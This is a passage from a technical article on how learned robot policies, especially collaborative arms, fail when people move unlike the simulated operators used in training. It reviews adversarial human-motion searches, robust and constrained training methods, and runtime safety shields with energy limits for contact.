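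Li and colleagues also checked how often the forecast regions contained the person's true position, which should be 90% of the time. Forty steps into the crossing test, the circles for the next step contained it 52% of the time and the ellipses 74%. The regions grow only after forecasting errors, and the researchers capped their size so that the robot could still find a way through. A policy that relies on such regions therefore has the least protection just after people change how they move.

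### What applies to a fixed arm

The collision rates themselves do not apply to a cobot cell. The crowd has one person for every seven square metres, and no separation monitor slows or stops the robot. Contact counts as a collision even when a pedestrian walks into a stationary robot, whereas an operator who touches a stationary arm is usually unharmed.

A wheeled robot can drive away from a crowd, but an arm has a fixed base and can only fold itself up or wait. Its elbow may hit someone even when the gripper is well clear. However, the arm's reach is limited, so it cannot hit an operator who is at the store.

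Some cobot policies are more exposed than the crowd robot to people who depart from the training model, because they react more slowly. In Li and colleagues' simulator, the robot chooses a new velocity every quarter of a second. A policy that commands an arm's joints directly can react about as quickly, but a scheduler cannot respond until its 20 s task is over.

Other findings depend less on the type of robot. A policy's score with the simulated people used in training is a poor guide to how it will do with others. Plain reinforcement learning collided about half as often as CrowdNav++ with the training pedestrians, but considerably more often with groups. The comparison of people who avoid the robot with people who ignore it is also relevant to cobots, because the designer of a cobot simulator has to choose between the same two behaviors. I expect the effect to be smaller in a cell with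 a protective stop, but I would not assume that it disappears.

### A person who interrupts the task

*HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested robot arms instead, and changed what the person does rather than how fast they do it. In its 13 simulated tasks, the person plays one of three roles. An instructor uses gestures or a demonstration to show the robot what to do. A collaborator works with it, for example by handing over an object. An intruder disrupts the task, and the robot has to keep clear and then recover.

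They tested three policies. GR00T N1.5 and π0.5 are vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. ACT learns by imitating demonstrations. In the table, the first number is the share of runs that succeeded and the second is a combined safety score, where 1 is best.

| Person's role | GR00T N1.5 | π0.5 | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
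| Instructor | 0.533 / 0.993 | 0.533 / 0.990 | 0.433 / 0.984 |
| Collaborator | 0.500 / 1.000 | 0.457 / 0.994 | 0.371 / 0.987 |
| Intruder | 0.100 / 0.735 | 0.100 / 0.729 | 0.100 / 0.721 |

With instructors, the policies mostly failed because they misread the gesture or started before the person had finished it. With collaborators, they often chose the right action but carried it out too early or too late. With intruders, they frequently continued the original plan after the person intervened, which brought the arm too close or left the task in an unrecoverable state. All three policies scored perfectly on step order in the intruder tasks, but they kept following the sequence after it had stopped making sense.

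The safety score is harder to interpret. It covers avoiding collisions and unsafe contact, recognising contradictory instructions, and recovering from disruption, but includes only the components that apply to each role. Some of the drop from 1.000 to 0.735 may come from failures to recover that endangered nobody, so it does not mean that the arm hit someone in a quarter of the runs.

Liu and colleagues also kept only ten test runs per task. The reported rates are consistent with three intruder tasks, so 0.100 is probably 3 successes in 30 runs. The true rate could then lie between about 2% and 27%. Even the upper end is well below the best results for the two cooperative roles.

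The intruder result is only partly a case of mismatch, because Liu and colleagues trained each policy on 50 examples of every task, including the intruder tasks. The test intrusions differed from those examples in timing, movement and starting positions. The result suggests that 50 examples per task are not enough to teach a policy to yield and recover. It does not show what happens when a person does something that training left out altogether, though it would be surprising if the policies handled that better.

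A small trial with a real arm was more encouraging. GR00T N1.5 trained on 20 real demonstrations per task succeeded in 3 of 30 runs. When it was trained in simulation first, it succeeded in 13 of 30, and its successes in the intruder task rose from none to four out of ten. Training with simulated people can therefore help a policy work around real ones. Liu and colleagues nevertheless warn against using the benchmark as a real-world safety evaluation, because its people are simulated and its model of contact is approximate.

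### Natural movements that make a robot fail

A fixed set of test behaviours can easily miss the one that causes an accident. Researchers can search for that behaviour instead, but an unrestricted search tends to find absurd movements, because almost any policy fails if the simulated person can thrash about. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) proposes RIGID, a method for finding movements that are both harmful and plausible.

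The test task comes from care work. A robot arm attached to a chair has to scratch an itch on the forearm or upper arm of the person sitting in it. Only the person knows where the itch is. The robot loses reward for touching the person anywhere else.

He and colleagues trained a simulated person and a robot together to cooperate, and then froze the person's behaviour. Next they trained a new robot policy to help this person, and it succeeded almost 100% of the time. They recorded 40 episodes of the pair, about ten minutes in total, as their reference for natural movement.

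Then they froze the robot policy $\pi_R$ and trained a new simulated person to make it fail. This person's policy maximises

$$-R(\pi_R, \pi'_H) - \lambda\, D(\pi'_H \,\|\, \pi_H)$$

where $\pi'_H$ is the new person's behaviour, $\pi_H$ the original person's, $R$ the robot's reward and $D$ a measure of how much the two people differ. To estimate $D$, the researchers trained a second network to distinguish the new person's movements from the recordings. With $\lambda = 0$, the new person can do anything that lowers the robot's reward. With a large $\lambda$, the new person has to move almost exactly like the original.

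No single value of $\lambda$ is obviously right, so He and colleagues repeated the training 54 times with values from 0.00001 to 10. They plotted each resulting simulated person by how natural the movements were and how badly the robot did. The outermost points form a frontier showing the worst outcome the search found at each level of naturalness. The area under this frontier summarises the result as a number between 0 and 1, and a smaller area means a more robust policy. Computing one frontier took about 650 hours of processor-core time.

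The policy had almost never failed with the person it was trained with, but it failed many times at intermediate levels of naturalness. Some of the failures that He and colleagues show are potentially serious, such as the arm hitting the person's head.

The RIGID study compared the frontier with the behavior of real people in virtual reality. Eight novices used the robot normally, and one of the researchers tried to make it fail. At equal naturalness, RIGID found movements that hurt the robot's performance more than anything these nine people did. The researcher also found that stretching out an arm sent the robot into an unstable rotation under one of the two policies tested, the one RIGID had rated less robust. This is some evidence that RIGID's ratings are accurate, but it comes from a single comparison between two policies.

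In another study, 15 novices compared movements from RIGID with the earlier users' movements that had similar naturalness scores. They saw little difference in how closely the two resembled the original person. In two studies with five people each, the scores for harm and naturalness broadly agreed with people's ratings.

He and colleagues then used the frontier to compare four ways of training the robot.

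| Training method | Area under the frontier (lower is better) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning with one simulated person | 0.630 | 100% |
| Training with three different simulated people | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM, which learns a compact description of each person's behaviour from a varied population | 0.668 | 95% |
| Plain reinforcement learning, then further training on failures found by RIGID | 0.473 | 100% |

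He and colleagues write that the existing robustness methods improved on plain reinforcement learning, but PALM did worse on this measure, with a larger area than plain reinforcement learning. The small differences may well be due to chance, since two plain policies that differed only in their random seed had visibly different frontiers. Further training on the discovered failures gave the best result on both measures, but that method had an advantage because the same kind of search supplied both its training cases and its test.

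This is early work on a single simulated task, in which "natural" has a narrow meaning. The reference person was produced by training in a simulator, so RIGID measured similarity to a synthetic person, not to people in general. He and colleagues say that recordings of real people could replace the synthetic reference. For a cobot, motion-capture data like those of Thumm and colleagues would be an obvious starting point.

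The network that scores naturalness also scores each moment separately. The search therefore found mostly unusual positions and little unusual timing. That would be a serious limitation in Marzi's cell, where timing causes most of the conflicts. For example, when an operator turns back for a dropped screw, the timing is unusual but the posture is ordinary at every moment.

### Simulated workers who try to get hit

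Engineers can use the same idea to test the protection around an industrial robot. They call this falsification because the test looks for a counterexample to the claim that the robot's cell is safe. Andersson and Kara (2021) trained a simulated worker to get hit by one of the largest robots made by ABB. They describe the work in *Falsification of Robot Safety Systems using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology written with ABB.

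The robot followed a fixed program. It slowed by 80% when the worker entered a yellow zone and stopped when the worker entered a red zone. Andersson and Kara left part of the robot's path outside both zones to see whether the worker would find the gap. The worker could turn by up to 20 degrees per step and change speed.

Andersson and Kara found it difficult to define the worker's reward. In an early version, the worker earned points for being close to the robot, and it learned to stand in the red zone beside the stopped robot. A later version penalised the worker for walking towards the robot in a collision, and after exploring at first, the worker stood still. Andersson and Kara then counted any collision in which the robot was moving, because a good protection should stop the robot even when someone is trying to get hit. With this reward, all ten collisions they mapped were in the unprotected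 area.

The search became more useful once it covered the robot's whole body, not just the tool at the end of its arm. The worker then often walked to the back of the robot, where a counterweight sticks out and moves through space outside the red zone. Andersson and Kara added a red zone around the base.

Training was unstable, however. The simulated worker sometimes lost a good solution it had learned, and the method needed retuning for each new workstation. So if no collision is found, the search may have failed, although any collision it finds in an accurate simulator is a real problem.

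The search by Huck, Ledermann and Kröger described earlier complements this approach because it can also find accidents that start with a mistake in the work, whereas Andersson and Kara's worker only walks. The number of mistakes in a sequence is roughly equivalent to RIGID's naturalness score but, unlike that score, reflects the order of events.

Neither search involved a learned robot policy, but both methods would work with one if the engineer froze the policy and let the search vary the worker. Rewarding the worker for causing protective stops as well as contacts would make sense, because a good monitor makes contacts rare and a search needs some successes to learn from.

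### A speed sweep for a cobot policy

The crowd studies measure a few changes in speed, and the adversarial searches show that some human behavior can lead to harm. None of these experiments tests one trained cobot policy while raising the operator's walking speed in steps. Such a test would show the speed at which the policy begins to fail and how quickly it gets worse as speed increases. It would take little extra work, since Marzi's packing cell and other simulators already have most of what is needed.

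An experiment in Marzi's cell could vary only the operator's speed, from 0.4 m/s, for someone who is tired or carrying a heavy load, to 3.0 m/s, for someone jogging. The policy trained at 0.7 m/s would stay fixed, as would the operator's pauses and equal odds between tasks.

The steps in operator speed have to be small near the training speed. At 0.7 m/s, a gripper change ends half a second before the operator is back from fetching components. At 0.72 m/s, the operator returns first, so a 3% increase is enough to break a rule that the policy may have learned. A sweep that jumped from 0.7 to 1.0 m/s would show a change but not the speed at which it happened. Small steps are also needed around the speed that the separation monitor assumes, where the robot may start to make contact with the operator instead of stopping in time.

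At each speed, the fixed policy needs to be compared with a policy trained at that speed and with the greedy scheduler. The first comparison separates mismatch from extra difficulty, using the equation above. The second shows whether the learned caution still helps when its timing is wrong. Because the copies of CrowdNav++ differed so much, it would be sensible to use at least three copies of each learned policy.

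The engineer should run each test twice, first with the monitor on and then with it off. The first run shows what an operator would experience, and the second shows how much the policy had been relying on the monitor. For each run, the engineer should record halts per order, completion time, the smallest distance between arm and operator, and the arm's speed at any contact. The results should include the spread as well as the averages, because averages alone would hide the worst orders.

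Halts are frequent enough to measure quickly. If they occur independently at a rate of 0.5 per order, 200 orders, or around 90 hours of simulated work, are enough to estimate the rate to within about 0.1. Measuring contacts takes far more orders. An engineer who sees no contacts in 3,000 orders can be 95% confident that the rate is below one per thousand orders. Running 3,000 orders takes about eight weeks of simulated work at each speed, which is still less than the months of simulated work used to train Marzi's policy.

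In a second round, the operator could change speed halfway along the route, as in Li and colleagues' test, because a policy that copes with people walking steadily at 0.8 and 1.8 m/s may still fail when someone switches between the two. The engineer could then repeat the most revealing speeds on the real arm, since simulated violation rates predicted real ones poorly in the object-handling benchmark described earlier. A motorised trolley could replace the operator in these tests, as it can approach a moving arm at 2 m/s without risk to anyone.

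## Safety margins built in during training

If a speed sweep shows that a policy begins to fail at 1.2 m/s, the engineer can retrain it with different simulated operators or a different objective. The four main ways to do this are to vary the operators, train for the worst one in a set, limit the risk of an unsafe event, and use a larger safe distance in the simulator than in the cell. Each makes the policy more cautious than the nominal operator requires and can slow production.

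In the formulas below, $J_M(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ beside an operator who follows model $M$.

### Varying the simulated operator

In domain randomisation, the simulator draws a new operator from a distribution $\mu$ for every training episode. One may walk at 0.5 m/s and linger at the bench, and the next may walk at 1.8 m/s. Training maximises the average reward over all of them:

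$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{M\sim\mu}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

The method is popular because it is simple. However, *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) warns that policies trained with it often break safety limits on real systems, partly because an average over simulated variants can underestimate the real cost. Marzi's rewards show how this could happen with operators.

Suppose the robot can start a task near the bench at once, with a probability $p$ of breaching the safe distance, or wait 20 s until the danger has passed. The wait carries a penalty of 0.6 (0.2 for the time and 0.4 for waiting), and a breach carries a penalty of 10. Counting only these two penalties, starting at once has the lower expected penalty whenever $p$ is below 6%.

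But a breach also ends the episode, so the policy loses the reward $V$ that it would still have earned. Starting at once is worth $(1-p)V - 10p$, and waiting first is worth $V - 0.6$. The two are equal at

$$p^{*} = \frac{0.6}{10+V}$$

A wait that ends after 5 s costs only 0.15, which lowers the break-even probability further.

| Reward still to earn | Break-even for a 20 s wait | Break-even for a 5 s wait |
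|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| 15, the bonus for finishing the order | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| 40, a rough figure for early in an order | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Now suppose that 1% of the simulated operators walk so fast that starting at once always causes a breach, while starting at once never causes one with the other 99%. The average probability of a breach is 1%, which is below every value in the 20 s column. Fast operators are therefore too rare in the training data to justify waiting, so the policy with the highest average reward never waits, and it breaches the safe distance with every fast operator it meets at that point. If the decision comes up once per order, that means one breach in about 45 hours of work.

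If the policy's input included the operator's speed, the policy could wait only for fast operators. This helps if they are already walking fast when the robot chooses its task, but not if they speed up during the task. The engineer can also make fast operators more common in training than in the cell. If they appear in 10% of training episodes, their share exceeds every break-even value in the table, so the policy waits, but without the speed input it waits for everyone.

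How the variation is spread over time also matters. If the simulator adds independent noise of 0.5 m/s to the walking speed ten times a second, the noise averages out to about 0.035 m/s over a 20 s walk, and the operator arrives almost exactly on schedule. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026), which trains a robot to assist a person steering it remotely, gives its simulated person noise that is correlated over time. In a simulated cobot cell, such noise could make an operator slow for a whole trip.

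### Training for the worst operator

A robust Markov decision process has a set of possible transition rules, called the uncertainty set, instead of a single rule. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines a policy's robust return as its expected return under the worst rule in the set. If $\mathcal{U}$ is a set of operator models, training looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{M\in\mathcal{U}}\; J_M(\pi)$$

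How often each operator occurs no longer matters. If the set includes the fast operator from the example, starting at once is worth $-10$ and waiting is worth $V-0.6$, so the policy waits even if only one person in a million walks that fast.

Finding the worst case is hard in general. A common simplification is rectangularity, which *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) explains as choosing the transition probabilities independently for each state and action. This makes the computation manageable, but it produces an implausible operator who speeds up whenever the arm heads for the bench, slows down whenever it needs the bench free, and turns back every time it stops waiting. Real people who hurry at one end of the cell usually hurry at the other. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, also covers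 uncertainty sets without this independence. One of them, called "lightning does not strike twice", limits how often the model can depart from its nominal values.

With Marzi's rewards, worst-case training against an extreme operator can also teach the policy to breach the safe distance. Suppose the worst operator in the set never leaves the bench, and every remaining task there would cause a breach. After about six minutes of waiting, the policy has lost more than the 10 points it would lose for a breach. Breaching immediately ends the episode and so gives the best worst-case reward. Anyone who combines worst-case training with these rewards would first have to stop breaches from ending episodes.

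A milder approach is to limit how far the worst operator can depart from a prediction. Christie and Losey (2025), in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, choose the robot's actions $u$ to minimise its cost $J$ against the most harmful human actions $w$ near the predicted actions $\hat w$:

$$\min_{u}\; \max_{w:\ \|w-\hat w\|^2\le\lambda}\; J(u,w)$$

The robot solves this problem repeatedly while it moves, instead of training a policy in advance, but the objective follows the same principle. In simulations with one to ten people, a larger $\lambda$ reduced collisions but lengthened the robot's path.

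The robot's prediction of how people will move still matters. In another simulation, people ignored, avoided or followed the robot, and collisions were generally fewest when the robot's model matched the person's behavior. A robot that assumed people would follow it kept further away from them but had more difficulty reaching its goal.

### Limits instead of penalties

A penalty fixes in advance how safety is weighed against production. Marzi's designer can change that weighting by adjusting the terms for either one. For example, removing the extra penalty for waiting would lower the total penalty for a 20 s wait from 0.6 to 0.2, and the first break-even value from 6% to 2%. But the designer can't tell from either number how many breaches the trained policy will cause.

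A hard limit starts from the acceptable number. With $U_H$ again standing for an unsafe event within $H$ steps, training solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{M\sim\mu}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P_{\pi,\mu}(U_H)\le\delta$$

In words, the policy maximizes its reward while keeping the probability of an unsafe event, averaged over the simulated operators, at or below $\delta$. A common method subtracts $\kappa$ from the reward for each unsafe event and adjusts $\kappa$ during training, raising it while the rate of unsafe events is above $\delta$ and lowering it once the rate falls below. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, describes this as the constrained method closest to an ordinary penalty.

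In the example with 1% fast operators, a 20 s wait is worthwhile only if the penalty exceeds $60-V$, which is between 20 and 60 for the values in the table. With a limit of 0.1%, training would automatically raise $\kappa$ into that range. A designer who set the penalty at 10 points would have to find the problem by testing.

A limit on the average has the same blind spot as an average reward, though. If $\delta$ is 1%, the policy that breaches with every fast operator is still acceptable. A limit on the tail closes this gap. If $q_M$ is the probability of a breach with operator $M$, the conditional value at risk is

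$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(q)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{M\sim\mu}\big[\max(q_M-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

This is the average breach probability among the worst fraction $\alpha$ of operators. In the example, it is 20% for $\alpha = 0.05$ and 100% for $\alpha = 0.01$, so the policy would fail a 1% limit in either case.

Averaging over the worst episodes, as Li and colleagues did for crowds, is less useful if the cost only records whether a breach happened. If fewer than 5% of episodes contain a breach, the worst 5% include all of those episodes, so their average cost is the overall breach rate multiplied by 20. This average adds information only when the cost also measures severity, such as the arm's speed at contact.

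A policy that meets a hard limit in simulation can still exceed it on a real robot. As and colleagues trained policies with randomisation and a cost limit for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. The policies met the limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both real machines.

A small theoretical example in the paper helps explain why a policy that meets its limit in simulation can exceed it in reality. Using illustrative numbers, suppose the limit on reaching a costly state is 55%. In simulation, the more rewarding of two actions leads to that state 55% of the time and the other does so 50% of the time. Training chooses the first action because it is just within the limit. If both probabilities are five percentage points higher in reality, only the second action is acceptable. Optimisation tends to use up whatever risk the limit allows, leaving no margin for error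 in the model.

As and colleagues therefore raise the cost wherever simulated variants disagree:

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\beta\sum_{j}\mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big)$$

Here $n$ variants of the simulator each predict the next state $s'$, $j$ runs over its components, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra cost. The resulting policies stayed within the limit on both machines. In the three simulated tasks used to test the number of variants, eight were enough and added little computing time. The paper also proves the method is safe, but the proof assumes the real system is close to the simulated ones, so it would not cover an operator far outside the training range.

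The experiments involved no people, and the method would need a change to work with Marzi's operator, who walks the same way whatever the arm does. The variants' disagreement about the operator's position would be similar for any two tasks of equal length, so it would not help the policy choose between them. An engineer could instead measure their disagreement about the smallest distance between arm and operator, which depends on the task.

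### A larger safe distance in the simulator

The fourth method leaves the simulated operator alone and changes when the penalty applies. With a margin $m$, Marzi's safety term becomes

$$r_{safety}=\begin{cases}-10 & \text{if } d<d_{safe}+m\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad m=(v_{max}-v_{train})(T_r+T_s)$$

where $v_{train}$ is the simulated operator's speed and $v_{max}$ the highest speed that the margin should cover. The policy loses points for approaches that the real monitor would permit. To cover an operator walking at 1.6 m/s, $m$ has to equal the 0.45 m shortfall calculated earlier. A threshold of 0.5 m, where the cell's monitor stops the arm, would become 0.95 m in training.

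This is easy to implement and to explain to a safety assessor, but it corrects only for the distance covered while the arm stops. It does not correct for an operator who returns ten seconds early during a 22 s task, because a distance margin alone would have to be larger than the cell to cover that.

Marzi's design creates two further problems. Episodes end at the first breach, so a threshold of 0.95 m would leave the policy with no training for an operator between 0.5 m and 0.95 m away, a situation the real cell allows. To avoid this, the penalty would have to apply without ending the episode. The robot also stops waiting once the operator is 1.7 m away, so with a threshold above 1.7 m it would choose new tasks while already in breach.

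A larger distance can also make the robot avoid useful work. If the training data show the arm slowing down too early, a scheduler like Faroni and colleagues' avoids tasks that would have run at full speed. That probably explains why their scheduler lost much of its advantage when it learned from distance thresholds that were too large. Those thresholds were an error, but a deliberate margin would have a similar effect.

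### Choosing the range

For the first three methods, the engineer has to decide which operators to include. Measurements in the cell are the best source for ordinary speeds and pauses, but they provide little information about rare ones. If none of 300 observed trips is faster than 1.6 m/s, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all trips exceed that speed. This calculation assumes that the trips are independent, which is not true of 300 trips by the same two people.

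Standard speeds help engineers set the range of operator movement used in training. That range should extend at least to the speed the separation monitor assumes, since otherwise the policy isn't trained for people the monitor is designed to protect. It should also cover foreseeable behaviour, such as an operator who jogs, turns back for a dropped part or stays at the bench to talk. Engineers can include these behaviours in a worst-case set without knowing how often they happen.

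The policy may fail just outside the range of speeds it was trained on. On the 14.4 m trip described earlier, an operator limited to 1.6 m/s in training takes at least 9.0 s to return, so the policy may learn to clear the bench after 8.9 s. An operator walking at 1.65 m/s returns after 8.7 s. A policy meant for operators who walk at up to 1.6 m/s therefore has to train with faster ones.

Some policies cope with a wider range of movement than they were trained on. *A Task-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Task-Motion Planner for Safe Human-Robot Cooperation* (2025) tested a learned scheduler in simulation after changing the distribution of the person's arm movements from Gaussian to uniform, so that the arms moved at random through the whole workspace. The scheduler maintained its performance, while a fixed task order did worse than before. But a separate motion planner steered the robot around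 the person throughout, and random movement differs from a person moving quickly toward the spot where the robot is working.

Varying each behaviour separately also misses combinations. An operator who is 1.7 m away when the robot stops waiting, and who then turns back at 0.7 m/s, comes within half a metre of the arm in 1.7 s. At 2.0 m/s, this takes 0.6 s. A designer who varies speed in some episodes and adds turning back in others never trains the policy on an operator who turns back at the higher speed.

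Drawing the operator's speed and whether they turn back at random in every episode is better, but independent draws make the combination too rare. If 2% of operators are fast and 2% turn back, only 0.04% do both. Marzi's 750,000 training decisions cover roughly 10,000 full orders, so training would include about four examples. In a real cell, people may well forget parts because they are hurrying. If half of the fast operators turned back, the combination would occur in 1% of orders, 25 times as often. The engineer can make the combination more common in training by defining operator profiles, such as a hurried operator who moves fast, pauses briefly and often turns back, and drawing one profile for each episode.

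### Generated human motion

Another way to vary the operators is to train the simulated person as well. *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (Ban, Nagai and colleagues, 2026) does this for a two-armed robot that helps people stand up from a chair or lifts and moves them.

The simulated person has joints, weight and limited strength, and responds to the robot's support. It earns reward for taking part in the task and for moving in a way that a second network cannot distinguish from motion-capture recordings. The recordings came from six people, with twelve demonstrations per task. The simulated person also receives a random code at the start of each episode and earns extra reward if another network can identify the code from the movement, so different codes produce different ways of standing up.

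Ban and colleagues measured realism by how closely a motion resembled the recordings, with higher scores being better. They measured diversity by how much the joint angles varied between episodes.

| Training of the simulated person | Realism score | Variation in joint angles |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings and random code | 0.384 | 5.2° |
| Recordings only | 0.356 | 1.7° |
| Random code only | 0.002 | 8.1° |
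| Neither | 0.003 | 2.8° |

The random code tripled the variation without making the movements less realistic. Without the recordings, it produced even more variation, but the postures were ones no real person would adopt.

A scripted controller then helped these simulated people, and the robot's policy learned by imitating the successful attempts. In simulation, it completed 95.7% of the stand-up trials and 74.0% of the lifts. For the stand-up task, Ban and colleagues also compared policies trained with people of full strength, people with a quarter of that strength, and a mixture of both, testing each policy at four levels of strength. The policy trained with the mixture succeeded in 95.7% of trials, the one trained only with the weaker, more demanding people in 94.0%, and the one trained only with strong people in 90.3%. With 300 trials per policy, the difference between the first two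 could easily be chance.

When tested on a manikin, the policy trained in simulation did not reliably raise the real robot's arms high enough. Ban and colleagues retrained it with five real demonstrations totalling less than six and a half minutes, and it then helped one able-bodied participant to stand. The robot moved at reduced speed with a supervisor at the emergency stop, and the paper gives no success rate for this test. Even with a fairly realistic simulated person, the policy still needed real data, at least in a task with so much physical contact.

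Training a cobot on generated motion would expose it to the accelerations and outstretched arms that Marzi's cube lacks. But the realism reward keeps the simulated person's movements close to the recorded ones. If nobody ran during the recordings, running earns a low realism reward, so training discourages it. To protect against rare movements, an engineer would have to record them deliberately or add them by hand.

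### What the extra caution costs

A policy trained for the worst case may be so cautious that it barely works. As and colleagues report that when they trained the four-legged robot with a robust method called RAMU at its default settings, it followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell over in the rest. Adding variety to training can also reduce performance. In the scratching task of He and colleagues, training with three simulated people lowered the success rate.

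RAMU's failure was not typical, however. On several simulated benchmarks, RAMU did about as well as the method of As and colleagues, whose policy completed every trial on the four-legged robot. On the race car, the cautious policy earned more reward than the one trained with plain randomisation, because the randomised policy often drove past its target.

Christie and Losey also found no loss of productivity when 24 people built a Lego tower while a small drone circled the room. With their method, the drone came within 0.5 m of participants significantly less often than with an existing planner, and it completed at least as many rounds. But because both planners assumed an opponent of some kind, the study shows more about the benefit of a better calculation than about the productivity lost by assuming the worst.

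In a cobot cell, excessive caution mostly means that the robot stands still. An order in Marzi's cell takes 26.7 minutes, so one extra 20 s wait adds about 1.2%, and twenty add 25%. In the example with 1% fast operators, the robot has to wait 100 times, for a total of 33 minutes, to prevent one breach. This is not worthwhile if the separation monitor would have stopped the arm in time, because an ordinary halt delays work by far less than half an hour. It becomes reasonable when the operator is too fast for the monitor and the breach could end in contact.

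The robot can often avoid the wait by working at the other end of the table, as Marzi's policy learned to do. A margin delays work least when the engineer gives the robot enough alternative tasks, and most in a cell where everything has to pass over the same bench.

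## Safety layers that can overrule the policy

Training with generous margins makes a policy cautious, but it does not guarantee safety around a person who behaves unlike the simulated ones. A safety layer checks every robot movement in the same way, regardless of the policy's training. Even a good layer does not necessarily make the policy's operator model irrelevant to safety, because the layer also relies on assumptions about people, and these differ from one design to another.

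### A stop ready before every movement

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built a layer of this kind, called a shield, for an arm with six joints. Every 0.2 s, the policy picks a new target position for the joints, and a planner works out the movement towards it. The shield runs 250 times a second. In each 4 ms cycle, it does the following:

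1. It takes the next 4 ms of the planned movement and adds a full stop at the end, with the arm braking as hard as the manufacturer permits.
2. It calculates every place that each part of the person's body could reach before the arm is at rest. This is the person's reachable set.
3. It calculates the space that the arm would pass through in the same time.
4. If the two regions do not overlap, the arm carries out the 4 ms of movement. If they do, the arm carries out the stop that the shield checked in the previous cycle.

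If a sensor places a point on the body at $p_0$ with an error of at most $\delta$, and no body part moves faster than $v_{max}$, that point must after time $t$ lie within

$$\mathcal{H}(t)=\{\,p : \|p-p_0\|\le \delta+v_{max}\,t\,\}$$

To keep the calculation fast, the shield encloses body parts and robot links in capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. One check takes about 0.5 ms.

The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. After that, it makes a movement only if the shield has checked a stop that can follow it. Otherwise, it carries out a stop that the shield has already checked. So it always has a safe stop available, whatever target the policy picks next. The arm brakes along its planned path. Pereira and colleagues, who used the same principle, think this may make it more predictable for the people nearby.

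The guarantee holds only if the person stays within the speed limit. Thumm and Althoff used 2 m/s for every part of the body, citing the 2010 edition of ISO 13855. They state no limit on acceleration, so the calculation allows a person to go from standstill to 2 m/s instantly in any direction.

At the robot's top joint speed of 2 radians per second, a joint needs about 0.225 s to stop, so the shield has to allow for 45 cm of human movement in every direction. Adding the assumption that nobody accelerates faster than 11 m/s², the figure calculated earlier for a quick reach, would reduce this to 27 cm for a person starting from rest. The robot could then work closer to people, but the guarantee would depend on a second limit that someone might exceed.

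### Training with and without the shield

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, using a motion-capture recording of a person who walks up to a table and works with a wrench. They varied the person's position by up to 20 cm and the start time by up to a second. In one experiment, the arm had to reach random positions. In the other, the person stood in the arm's direct path, so the arm had to go around them or wait.

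With random positions, the unshielded policy had a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes. When the person was in the way, it collided in almost every episode in the first half of training and in about 25% in the second half. Neither a large penalty for collisions nor letting the policy act more often helped. The shielded policy had no dangerous collisions in either experiment.

The shield also helped the policy learn. A collision ended the episode, so the unshielded policy seldom got past the person and never learned to go around them. The shield turned these collisions into stops, which gave the policy time to find the longer route. With random positions, where the person was less often in the way, both policies reached their target in about 65% of episodes, and the unshielded one learned slightly faster.

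About 10% of the shielded episodes with random positions ended when the person walked into the stationary arm, which Thumm and Althoff count as safe. Real people would probably do this less often, because the person's motion was a replayed recording that could not respond to the arm. The experiments confirm that the shield works when its assumptions hold, but one recording of one person is not enough to show how often real operators exceed 2 m/s.

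### Allowing light contact

A robot that must stop before any possible contact can hardly share a bench with anyone, and some contact is harmless, as when two people working at the same bench touch now and then. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) therefore extends the shield, under the name SARA shield, to permit contact if the arm's energy is low enough.

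The shield calculates the same reachable sets, but an overlap no longer means the arm has to stop. It first checks whether the arm could trap the person against a table, a wall or another part of the robot. It rules out trapping if the person cannot reach the surface, if the gap is wider than the body part, or if every point on that part of the arm is moving away from the surface. If none of these applies, it uses the strict energy limits for a trapped body part. Otherwise it uses the limits for a body part that is free to recoil, which for sharp tools are much higher than the limits for a trapped one.

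The table shows some of these energy limits as speeds. The conversion uses an effective moving mass of 4.26 kg, the value calculated for the test arm at one contact point.

| Contact | Energy limit | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt surface against a hand, free or trapped | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Edge against a free hand | 0.375 J | 0.42 m/s |
| Any shape against a free face | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |
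| Edge against a trapped hand | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s |

An edge pressing a hand against a table at 0.25 m/s would have more than six times the energy these limits permit, even though a common rule treats robots as harmless below that speed.

Thumm and colleagues had the arm strike a force sensor with four tool shapes, using the settings for five parts of the body, and no measurement exceeded its limit. In a second test, the arm struck a pendulum, which rose less than the energy limit allowed. These tests confirm that the arm stays within the energy limits. Whether the limits prevent injury depends on the accuracy of the studies they are based on, and the results of those studies vary widely.

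SARA shield assumes that no body part approaches the robot faster than 1.6 m/s, although the safety standard uses 2.0 m/s for hands. It also assumes that people do not actively move into a painful contact, so its energy calculation includes only the robot's speed. If the arm moves at 0.42 m/s, the limit for an edge against a free hand, and the hand moves towards it at 1.6 m/s, they meet at 2.02 m/s and the impact energy is about 23 times as high as if the hand had been still. The 2022 shield does not need the second assumption because it stops the arm before the person can reach it.

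### Control barrier functions

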